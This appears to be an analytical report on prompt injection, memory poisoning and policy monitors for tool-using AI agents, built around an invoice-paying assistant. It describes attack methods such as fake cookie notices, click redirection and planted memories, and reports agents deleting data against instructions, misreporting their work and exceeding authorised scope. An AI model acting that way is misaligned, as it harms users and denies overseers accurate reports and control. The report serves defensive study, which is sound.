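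Foerster and colleagues tried two cross-checks. The first compared the vision model's answer with the page's code. It caught the fake notice in static Google banners, where the code identifies the frame as an advertisement, but missed it in HTML5 banners, where the attacker could replace that frame with one for a cookie notice. The second cross-check used another model to confirm the first model's answer. It had trouble telling fake cookie notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate actions. An attack that subtly altered the advertisement's pixels got past this check even at a setting that produced many false alarms.

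The tests did not use CaMeL's label policies, which would be hard to write for this kind of agent. When an agent makes a call to send an email, software can check the recipient, but a click at certain coordinates might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is there.

An attacker can also change where a click lands without changing which branch the program takes. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on the same CaMeL-based agent as it tried to upvote a particular post on a forum. The agent's program called a vision model to find the upvote button, then clicked the coordinates the model returned. Planted content on the page made the model return the position of another post's downvote button. The attack worked in four of five runs, and each time the program ran exactly as written. Five runs of one task can't establish a success rate,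 but they show that a fixed program doesn't protect the step that converts "the upvote button" into screen coordinates.

Secure-CUA, their own system, hides untrusted regions of the screen both from the model that chooses the action and from the model that finds the button. Before each action, the first model writes a short program that fixes which questions it will ask about the hidden content and how the answers may be used. If $o^T$ is the trusted part of the screen and $o^U$ the untrusted part, the action must have the form

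$$a = f^{\text{act}}\big(o^T,\; f^{\text{end}}(o^U)\big).$$

Here $f^{\text{end}}$ extracts the permitted values and $f^{\text{act}}$ determines what they can affect. The program fixes both functions before it obtains any values. Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The review determines what the agent types, but it can't make the agent type it into the Title field. Masking alone doesn't give this protection if the answers go back to the main model, because nothing then limits how that model uses them.

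Over 6,000 runs with no attacker, Secure-CUA completed 53.55 per cent of tasks, compared with 55.12 per cent for an undefended agent and 13.17 per cent for the CaMeL-based agent. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the undefended agent. Choudhary and colleagues didn't measure how often attacks on Secure-CUA succeed, and instead rely on a proof that assumes, among other things, that all attacker-controlled content is correctly labelled as untrusted.

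Even if the proof's assumptions hold, $f^{\text{end}}$ can return a false value. If the review is a lie, the agent will copy the lie into the correct field. Restricting answers to numbers, fixed options or yes and no would limit the false values it could return, but 47.6 per cent of Secure-CUA's queries were for free text, which suggests that many ordinary tasks need it.

The protection a fixed plan gives depends on what the plan leaves undecided. Garby and colleagues found an extreme case when they ran CaMeL without its policy checks on a task that said to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. The plan was fixed before the agent read anything untrusted, but the file's contents still determined which tools were called, and two attacks succeeded.

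More specific plans are harder to steer. Foerster and colleagues point out that one false answer may be enough to exploit a generic routine, while diverting a transfer of funds could require several coordinated false answers.

### Paying whatever the document says

AgentDojo's banking suite includes tasks in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs against the LLMBDA agent, both on one such task. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. Because the user had asked the agent to pay as the file directed, there was no stray instruction for it to ignore.

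Garby and colleagues argue that four independent systems (their own agent, CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT) fail on the same cases, and that this supports treating those cases as the semantic limit of information-flow defences. However, Garby and colleagues are grouping two different cases together. The table shows which systems failed on each, using their account for CaMeL and FIDES.

| System | Payment directed by a document | Hotel review quoted to the user |
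|---|---|---|
| LLMBDA agent | Failed in two runs | Not tested |
| CaMeL | Failed once | Failed once |
| FIDES | Not stated | Set aside as out of scope |
| TACIT | No failures in 288 banking trials | Failed once |

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) introduces TACIT, which has the agent write its actions as programs in Scala. The compiler rejects any program that would send protected data somewhere it shouldn't go. The AgentDojo benchmark counted one attack as successful in 1,926 trials, but that case was hardly a failure. The user had asked the agent to book a certain hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel and then quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo's scoring searched the output for the other hotel's name, found it in the quotation and recorded a success for the attacker.

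Garby and colleagues attribute the remaining case, the document-directed payment, to only two of the four systems. TACIT had no failures in banking, and APEX reported none anywhere on AgentDojo. These results don't show that either system can distinguish a genuine bill from a false one, because the model may have ignored the false bill or the agent may have failed to pay any bill. TACIT completed only 57 to 59 per cent of the banking tasks.

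If a genuine bill and a false one arrive by the same route and receive the same labels, a rule that checks only labels must allow both or refuse both. Both outcomes occurred with the LLMBDA agent. With its endorse step, it could make payments based on a file, and the attack sometimes worked. Removing that step stopped the attack, but the honest tasks that required such payments also failed.

Information-flow control has a semantic limit here, but only for rules that consider just where data came from and who may read it. Finer labels would help if, for instance, the supplier signed its bills and the attacker couldn't forge the signature, but no label will help if the approved supplier is lying. A rule that compares the amount with a purchase order can distinguish two bills with identical labels. Such a rule is as deterministic as a label check, although it needs a second record to compare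 against.

### Misleading text and planted memories

Sometimes a person takes the harmful action instead of the agent. A poisoned report might lead an agent to recommend a bad supplier in a summary, and a bookkeeper then signs the contract. The agent has only read a document and written a summary, so a policy monitor has no suspicious tool call to block. Narisetty and colleagues point out that an injection can also make the agent's answer include an instruction to the user, such as to call a certain phone number. They expect the problem to grow as people act on more text written by agents.

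Controls on information flow usually permit this route, because the user is supposed to receive the answer. For instance, TACIT's policy allows public hotel reviews to reach the user. TACIT is designed to protect against unauthorised access and leaks, not to ensure that the agent's output is correct.

Measuring harm carried by text is difficult too. AgentDojo penalised TACIT for a faithful quotation. A test can also miss real harm. In one of Narisetty and colleagues' tests, a calendar entry contained an instruction to send a security code to an outsider. The small model ignored it and correctly summarised the day's appointments, so the attack failed. If the entry had contained a false meeting time instead, the summary would have repeated it, and a test that checked only for the outgoing email would still have recorded no attack.

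Influence can last longer if the agent keeps notes between sessions. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false information into those notes. For example, an email to the invoice assistant might falsely state that a supplier's new price, agreed last week, is £35 a box. The assistant records this as a fact. A month later it checks the supplier's invoice against its notes, finds that they match and pays. By then the assistant can no longer see the email, and the false price looks like its own knowledge. Choudhary and colleagues cite earlier work in which corrupted memories and internal plans redirected what agents did next.

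The obvious remedy is to label each note with its source. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* points out that labels are easily lost once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. Secure-CUA deals with this by keeping untrusted values out of the main model's history and masking any that the agent has typed into a page. An operator could also stop the agent from writing notes after it has read untrusted content, but the agent would then forget useful things as well. Even a correct label shows only that the price came from an email, not whether it is true.

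### An approved supplier inflates a bill

Suppose the company has ordered 60 boxes of paper at £30 each, which comes to £1,800. The supplier delivers them and sends an invoice for 60 boxes at £35, or £2,100. The email and the account number are both genuine. Payments above £2,500 need the bookkeeper's approval.

The classifier finds no instruction because there isn't one. The supplier is on the list of approved payees, and the payment is below both the cap and the approval threshold. A CaMeL plan runs as written, and the amount satisfies an APEX contract because it came from the supplier's invoice, as the request allows. The company loses £300, or £3,600 a year if the supplier does this every month.

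Ordinary software can catch this by corroborating the invoice against the purchase order and the delivery record before paying, a check that accountants call a three-way match. The invoice price is £35 and the order price is £30, so the software holds the payment. The check guarantees that the company won't pay for more boxes than it received or more per box than it agreed to, provided both records are correct and every payment goes through the check.

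Several kinds of overcharging would remain. Companies often tolerate small differences so that rounding and delivery charges don't hold up payments. A tolerance of 2 per cent would let this supplier add £36 to every bill. Some work also has no delivery to count, so if a consultant bills for 30 hours after working 25, the company may have only the consultant's own record of the hours.

The records also have to be independent of the supplier. If the assistant updates purchase orders from incoming email, the supplier can announce a new price first and bill it later, and the invoice will match the purchase order. The cross-checks on the fake cookie notice had a similar weakness. The attacker controlled both the picture of the advertisement and the code behind it, so comparing them didn't always help.

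Accepting invoices only from trusted sources, such as a portal where each supplier has to log in, would exclude strangers and make forged emails useless. It wouldn't stop a criminal who had stolen a supplier's password, or this supplier, who would log in and submit the same inflated bill.

Structured fields leave less room for persuasion. The supplier would fill in a form with an order number, a quantity and a unit price instead of sending an email. The assistant would never read a paragraph about rising paper costs, and the software could check each number against a permitted range. A number can still be false, so the form works best when the software also matches the bill against the order. The form also has no place for an honest explanation. If the supplier has a good reason to charge more this month, such as an urgent delivery that the company requested by phone, the software will hold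 that bill too, and the bookkeeper will have to resolve it.

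## Instructions the agent misunderstands

Even if every supplier is honest and no stranger writes to the company, the assistant can still pay bills that the bookkeeper wanted to leave unpaid. Her request goes through several conversions before it becomes a payment, and each can lose part of what she meant.

### From an aim to a payment

This month the bookkeeper wants to pay the company's bills on time, but she doesn't want to pay the printer, whose last job was faulty, or to run the account down before payday. She types "read this month's supplier emails and pay the invoices that are due". Because she doesn't mention the printer or payday, no later step can work out those two limits from her instruction.

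The model then has to decide what the words mean. "Due" could mean due by today or due by the end of the month. Suppose the model chooses the second meaning and writes a plan or a permission policy to match, such as "pay each invoice in this month's mail with a due date on or before the 31st". Software needs an exact rule, so the rule contains only the chosen meaning, and nothing in it shows that the original sentence was ambiguous.

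This step can also omit limits that people take for granted. The proof behind *APEX*, which compiles a request into a contract, assumes that the contract includes any limits on repeated or cumulative actions. The bookkeeper didn't say to pay each invoice only once, because a human assistant wouldn't need to be told. If a supplier sends an invoice and later a reminder with the same invoice attached, a contract without that limit permits two payments.

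The last step is the tool call, which contains a payee, an account and an amount. The payment software receives only these values, so it can't check how the agent interpreted "due".

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context together don't determine the intended sequence of actions. By this definition, "pay the invoices that are due" can be underspecified in one company and clear in another whose standing instructions define "due" as "within seven days". The table lists four ways this request can go wrong.

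| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The words have two plausible meanings | The assistant pays bills due on the 28th when she meant only those due today |
| Missing detail | The request omits a fact the agent needs | The company has two bank accounts, and the assistant pays from the one reserved for tax |
| Unstated limits | The user takes a condition for granted | The assistant pays the printer's disputed bill |
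| Excess scope | The agent does more than the task requires | The assistant pays the bills, then sets up automatic payments for future ones |

An agent may notice an ambiguous word, because the word is in the text, or missing information, such as an account number that the payment tool requires. It is less likely to notice an unstated limit, because nothing in the request indicates one. An agent may also understand a task correctly and still go beyond its scope.

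### Why the monitor agrees with the mistake

Let $I$ be the set of tool calls the user would want, $P$ the set that the policy permits, and $E$ the calls that the system carries out. A working policy monitor guarantees that

$$E \subseteq P.$$

The user wants $E \subseteq I$. The monitor can guarantee this only if $P \subseteq I$, meaning the policy permits nothing she would object to. Nobody can prove that, because a proof needs a written specification and $I$ isn't written down.

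This is why proofs about these systems, including the one for *APEX*, assume that the policy is faithful to the request. That assumption is still weaker than $P \subseteq I$, because the bookkeeper's words authorise paying the printer.

Often a model reads the request twice, once to choose the agent's actions and once to write the policy, as one small model did when Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent. If the model takes "due" to mean "by the end of the month" both times, it will propose paying a bill due on the 28th and write a rule that allows the payment, so the monitor will find no conflict. Narisetty and colleagues remark that a policy written by a language model "strains verifiability", one of the classical requirements for a monitor.

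A second model would help only if it read the request differently from the first, and models with similar training may well read it the same way by default. The list of approved payees and the payment cap don't have this problem, because the operator wrote them without reading today's request. They limit how much money a misreading can lose, but they don't distinguish a bill due today from one due on the 28th.

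Policies that are too narrow are easier to find than policies that are too broad, because the user complains when a legitimate payment fails. *APEX* tested three models as the defender. On the MCPTox benchmark, the agent completed 67.21 per cent of tasks under attack when GLM-5.2 wrote the contracts and 80.92 per cent when GPT-5.6 Sol did, a difference *APEX* attributes to GPT-5.6 Sol's more accurate contracts. No attack succeeded with either model. But these results would not show whether a contract was too broad in a way that no test attack exploited.

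### How accurately models write policies

Researchers have measured how well models convert written access requirements, such as who may open a patient's record, into enforceable rules. These requirements are more formal than a one-line request to an agent, so the error rates are only a rough guide to how often an invoice assistant would make mistakes.

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model wrote policies in the Rego language from a single prompt. Of the policies meant to forbid something, 62.5 per cent were wrong. Some compiled without errors but prohibited nothing, because they contained no working rule against the action. The model left out the ownership condition in 60 per cent of the policies that needed one, and the status condition in 44 per cent. One kind of error turned a permission for "the assigned nurse" into a permission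 for every nurse.

The phrase "that are due" is a condition on an invoice's status. A policy that omitted this condition would let the assistant pay every invoice in the mailbox. The single prompt was the baseline that the paper's method was meant to improve on, so a careful developer should get better results than these.

Other errors are easy to miss even when someone reads the policy. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a requirement to let developers read project files. The files are all in "project-data", but a model might grant access to everything whose name starts with "project-". The paper adds that people also struggle to work out exactly what their own hand-written policies allow.

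A model can check each finished rule against the sentence it came from. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this on 650 deliberately inserted errors, and the model found 94.6 per cent of them, including every case in which permission and prohibition had been swapped. The errors that the extraction itself had made were a more realistic test, and the model missed five of those. All five were well-formed rules that stayed close to the sentence's wording, and three had lost a condition. So the check is weakest on a kind of error that the Rego study found to be common. Because it compares the rule only with the sentence, it also can't detect anything the sentence leaves out, such as the printer in the bookkeeper's example.

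### Whether agents ask

A short question would settle what "due" means, but models often don't ask one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several studies of this. Noisy-ToolBench removed information from requests or made them ambiguous, and found that agents tended to make up the missing values instead of asking for them. ClarifyMT-Bench found that ten models consistently tended to ask too little, and that this got worse as conversations grew longer.

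*AgentAbstain* pairs each incomplete or ambiguous task with a version on which the agent should go ahead. Without these pairs, an agent that questioned every request would get a perfect score, even though it would be too frustrating to use.

A model may notice that an instruction is ambiguous and still not ask about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to classify it, but rarely mentioned the ambiguity when asked to answer it. Supplying relevant documents made their answers more accurate but also made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The study tested question answering, not tool calls. If the effect carries over to agents, it could make the invoice assistant less likely to ask, because its context is always full of emails.

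Telling a model to ask when unsure is not enough, according to Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* In their experiments, models with such prompts either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters instead, and rewarded each question by how much the user's reply $r$ improved the chance of the right answer $y^*$ to a query $x$:

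$$\log p(y^* \mid x, r) - \log p(y^* \mid x).$$

A fixed reference model supplied the probabilities, and a separate reward taught the model when to ask at all. The trained model outperformed the strongest outside competitor, which was larger, across three benchmarks. But the method requires a known right answer for every training question, and it would be difficult to write one for everything a bookkeeper leaves unsaid.

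*LHAW* (2026) removed details from longer tasks in a controlled way and ran the tasks repeatedly to see where the agents ended up. Some agents cut corners or removed restrictions. The study also found that an agent doesn't need to ask about every missing detail, because it can find some itself, for example by listing the contents of a folder. The invoice assistant might learn from past payments that the company always pays on the due date. That would settle the ambiguity but could make the printer problem worse, because past payments would show the printer being paid every month.

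### Deletions that nobody asked for

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

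In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. By her account, this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the agent's context to make room, and it lost her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

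Neither case involved an attacker or a vague request. Lemkin's agent acted against a limit he had stated, and Yue's agent received a limit but later lost it, so clearer wording would not have helped. A rule outside the model that blocked unconfirmed deletions would have stopped both, provided the agent could not bypass it. Vague requests may well cause more errors overall, but minor errors, such as paying a bill three weeks early, don't make the news.

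### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a task

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also did poorly on what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, because it would proceed without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

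Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up as soon as a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to this. An agent trained to get past obstacles may also get past ones the user put there on purpose, although the report doesn't say this is what happened.

The published reasons for scrapping the GPT-6.1 Astra release don't show that the model misunderstood its instructions. Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra suggest that some failures of scope occur even when the model recognises the limit. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran the earlier model through simulated cyber-security tasks. The model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway because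 it considered the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. It completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. The institute tested it without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected some of its behaviour.

OpenAI's test of the same model gave a very different result. It measured how often a model went beyond its authorised target when its task was difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent. The two tests used different tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but an operator who had seen only the 0 per cent result would have been badly misled. OpenAI later added a caution to the model's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

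Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) says that, according to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol more often omit obstacles they met from reports on their work. OpenAI said it was investigating why.

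### What the remedies cost and what they miss

Questions interrupt the user, so an agent should ask only when a wrong guess would be expensive enough. If $p$ is the chance that its reading is wrong, $L$ the resulting loss and $c$ the cost of the interruption, it should ask when

$$pL > c.$$

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the bookkeeper meant "due today", and that paying early would cost the company £200 in overdraft charges. The expected loss is £20, which is worth a ten-second question. But the agent has to estimate the probability itself, and if it hasn't noticed the second meaning, it will put the probability near zero and never ask. Unstated limits mostly stay unstated for the same reason, because the agent doesn't realise there is anything to ask about.

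The agent can also restate its plan before it starts. The restatement takes the user a little time to read and helps only if it is more precise than the request. The bookkeeper learns nothing from "I will pay the invoices that are due." If the agent writes "I will pay all invoices due by the 31st from the current account," she can correct the date or the account, but the plan still doesn't mention the printer.

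The restatement also has to match the rules the software will enforce. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discusses systems that let the user approve, narrow or reject a readable version of the permissions. It concludes that no current approach guarantees that the permissions match the user's intent. Most people find it hard to check rules that are precise enough for software to enforce, and the descriptions they can check easily tend to be too loose to enforce.

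A preview shows the actual calls before they run. For the invoice assistant, this would be a list of payees, amounts and dates, including the printer's. A preview is the first of these remedies that could expose the unstated limit, although the bookkeeper might not notice it. Checking takes longer as the number of actions grows, and thirty payments take much longer to check than one sentence. A list of proposed payments also won't reveal an invoice that the assistant wrongly skipped. Ordinary software should build the list from the pending calls, because a model that misreports its own actions could produce a misleading one.

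Making actions reversible helps even when nobody spots the mistake beforehand. The assistant could schedule payments for the next day instead of sending them at once, and a mail agent could move messages to a recovery folder instead of erasing them. Lemkin got his data back because the database could be rolled back. Such safeguards can cause delays and occasionally a late fee. Errors still become permanent if nobody notices them in time, and some actions, such as sending a confidential email, cannot be undone at all.

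Explicit scopes set limits in advance. For example, a fixed template can permit only payments due within seven days, from one account, with each invoice number paid once. This resolves the ambiguity, specifies the missing account, prevents the duplicate payment, and forbids setting up automatic payments. But it makes the assistant less flexible. If a supplier needs a deposit next month, someone has to change the template or make the payment by hand.

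Users who write an agent's permission rules themselves tend to put off decisions until the agent asks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group wrote rules in advance that allowed a category of action, forbade it or required the agent to ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The group let through 148 overreaching actions, 15 automatically under an "allow" rule and 133 after the user approved them.

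Software could instead predict what each user would permit. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) did this for data access, and its predictions were 94.4 per cent accurate when the system was confident. For users with no history of choices, accuracy was 66.9 per cent. Even at the higher rate, an assistant that made thirty such decisions a month would get one or two wrong. Earlier choices also can't reflect a dispute that began this week, so the software would probably predict that the user would permit paying the printer.

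## Reasoning errors with no attacker involved

Suppose the bookkeeper's request is clear and every email is genuine. She asks the assistant to pay each invoice due this week exactly once. It sends £640 to the stationer, but the bank's reply is slow and the payment tool reports a timeout. The assistant assumes the payment failed and sends it again, and both payments go through.

### Permitted and correct

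The duplicate payment passes every check because it goes to an approved supplier, stays below the limits and matches a genuine invoice. The tool calls for the two payments are also identical, so a rule based only on the call has to allow both or refuse both, although only one was correct.

An access rule determines whether an agent may take an action, but whether the action is correct depends on the task and on what has already happened. An operator can build some of this context into a rule, such as one that lets the agent pay each invoice number only once. Such a rule prevents only the kind of mistake that someone anticipated when writing it.

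### How agents go wrong unaided

Some errors start with an invented fact. A language model produces likely text, so it may fill a gap with something plausible. If an invoice has no due date, the assistant might assume 30 days, because that is a common term. Syed and colleagues point out that an invented fact can become an incorrect tool call and then influence later steps. (False facts that come from a deceptive email have a different cause but can lead to the same payment.)

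The assistant can also have the facts right but put the wrong values in the tool call. If the payment tool expects pence, an assistant that enters 640 to pay £640 sends the stationer £6.40. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. A language model judged the violations, which the researchers acknowledge is a source of error.

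Agents can lose constraints during long tasks, as OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait for her approval. A constraint is easier to lose than most facts because it has to affect every later step, whereas an account number matters only when the agent makes the payment.

Agents also falsely report that tasks are complete. The model writes the final report, and nothing forces the report to match what the tools did. If the assistant reports that twelve invoices were paid when one transfer failed, the bookkeeper has no reason to look for the failed payment. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that work OpenAI's agents had apparently completed could contain mistakes needing substantial correction.

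An agent can produce different results each time it is given the same request. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and a parameter called temperature controls how random the choice is. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the provider allowed, which removes that randomness, but outcomes still varied. Rounding errors can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, and a tiny numerical difference may change one token and then everything after it. A successful trial run therefore doesn't guarantee that the next run will succeed.

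### Average success and success every time

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes average success, the share of all runs that succeed, from the share of tasks on which every repeated run succeeds. Researchers write the second, stricter measure as pass^k, where $k$ is the number of runs per task. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ succeed is $p^k$.

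A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs. It matters to an attacker, who needs only one success, but pass^k matters to the bookkeeper because she needs the assistant to get the payments right every month.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure outcome consistency. If a share $s$ of an agent's runs on a task succeed, the task scores $(2s-1)^2$, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. This average is 1 when each task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task succeeds half the time. The table shows what the three measures would be for some imaginary agents over many runs.

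| Agent | Average success | Success on all of five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves eight tasks in ten, never the other two | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 80% | 33% | 0.36 |
| Never solves anything | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The first two agents have the same average, but an operator can find the tasks the first one fails and give them to a person. The second agent might fail any task next time. The last row shows why consistency is useful only alongside a measure of success.

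Real agents fall between the first two rows. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation non-profit METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

Estimating pass^k takes many runs. With $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the usual estimate is

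$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. *AgentWorld* (2026) applies it to an agent that succeeded in eight of ten trials and gets 2.2 per cent for $k=8$, because only one of the 45 possible groups qualifies. It interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate were 80 per cent on every independent run, that chance would be $0.8^8$, or about 17 per cent. The estimate is correct on average over many evaluations, but ten runs are too few to reveal much about eight successes in a row.

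Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. Besides τ-bench, they used GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. Overall reliability had improved only slightly in 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the request, although they coped well with injected tool failures.

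Some failures recur on every run. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents, including newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, three attempts at each of several multi-stage analytical tasks. In one category, 11 of the agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on only 11.1 per cent of tasks. The failures persisted across attempts, so rerunning these tasks would not have helped much.

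### Whether the agent can tell when it is wrong

If an agent could reliably tell which of its answers were doubtful, a person could check just those. Calibration measures part of this ability. An agent is well calibrated if, among the tasks on which it states 80 per cent confidence, it succeeds on about 80 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent for its confidence after it had finished, and sorted the answers into groups by confidence. Their score is

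$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar c_b\rvert,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, $\bar c_b$ is its average stated confidence and $\bar y_b$ the share that succeeded.

Good calibration doesn't necessarily help the bookkeeper decide which payments to check. Suppose the assistant makes 30 payments, gets 27 right and states 90 per cent confidence in each. It is perfectly calibrated, but she can't use its confidence to find the three mistakes. For that, she needs its confidence to have good discrimination, meaning that successes tend to get higher confidence than failures.

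Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models and was particularly good in the Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Because a good result on one task may not hold for another, an operator who plans to review only low-confidence payments needs to measure discrimination on payments.

### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

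Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds independently 99 per cent of the time, and any error ruins the task, the chance of finishing correctly is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605,$$

or about 61 per cent. To finish 99 per cent of such tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.98 per cent of steps right.

The steps in a real task are not independent. A badly scanned invoice may cause several errors at once, and a wrong date early in a task can spoil every later step that uses it. An agent that averages 99 per cent accuracy per step over 50 steps could finish anywhere from 50 per cent of tasks correctly, if no two errors fall in the same run, to 99 per cent, if all the errors fall in the same 1 per cent of runs.

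Some errors can be repaired. If the assistant misspells a supplier's name in a search, it gets no results and can try again. If it notices and repairs nine errors in ten, and steps are otherwise independent, the chance of finishing correctly rises to $0.999^{50}$, or about 95 per cent. But agents mostly notice errors that produce a visible failure, and a duplicate payment looks like a success because the bank confirms it. In the stationer's case, the attempt at recovery caused the error. How errors accumulate over long sessions is still an open research question, according to Rabanser and colleagues.

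### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, where length is the time skilled people need for the same task. It runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50 per cent. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work unattended.

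In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates. Its 50 per cent horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it is expected to succeed half the time, was at least 16 hours. At 80 per cent success the horizon was a little over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. An 80 per cent success rate still means that one attempt in five fails, which would be unacceptable for paying bills.

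METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A standard logistic curve through 16 hours at 50 per cent and three hours at 80 per cent gives a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes, but this is only a rough illustration because the curve may not fit such short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models.

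The longest horizons are uncertain too. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cyber-security. They are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be scored automatically. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of them are "punishing". Paying invoices is more punishing than most coding, because the assistant can't simply take back a payment the way a programmer can run code again.

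In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He doesn't give the success rate, so this result can't be compared directly with either figure for Mythos Preview. Models were weaker where the work required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

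Success rates in actual work look lower. TechRadar reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the company's two-to-four-hour research assignments without human intervention, up from 23 per cent in March. For assignments estimated at four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like this to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about current capabilities. OpenAI and METR count success differently, so the gap doesn't prove that METR's measurements are wrong. But METR itself has found that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

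These figures estimate how often agents finish tasks when nobody is trying to mislead them. They don't measure security, and Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks. A more capable model may be easier to attack, as Claude Mythos 5 was in Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an operator might read it to look for mistakes. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt, through the written steps, to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer by a path that bypasses those steps, which may still look plausible.

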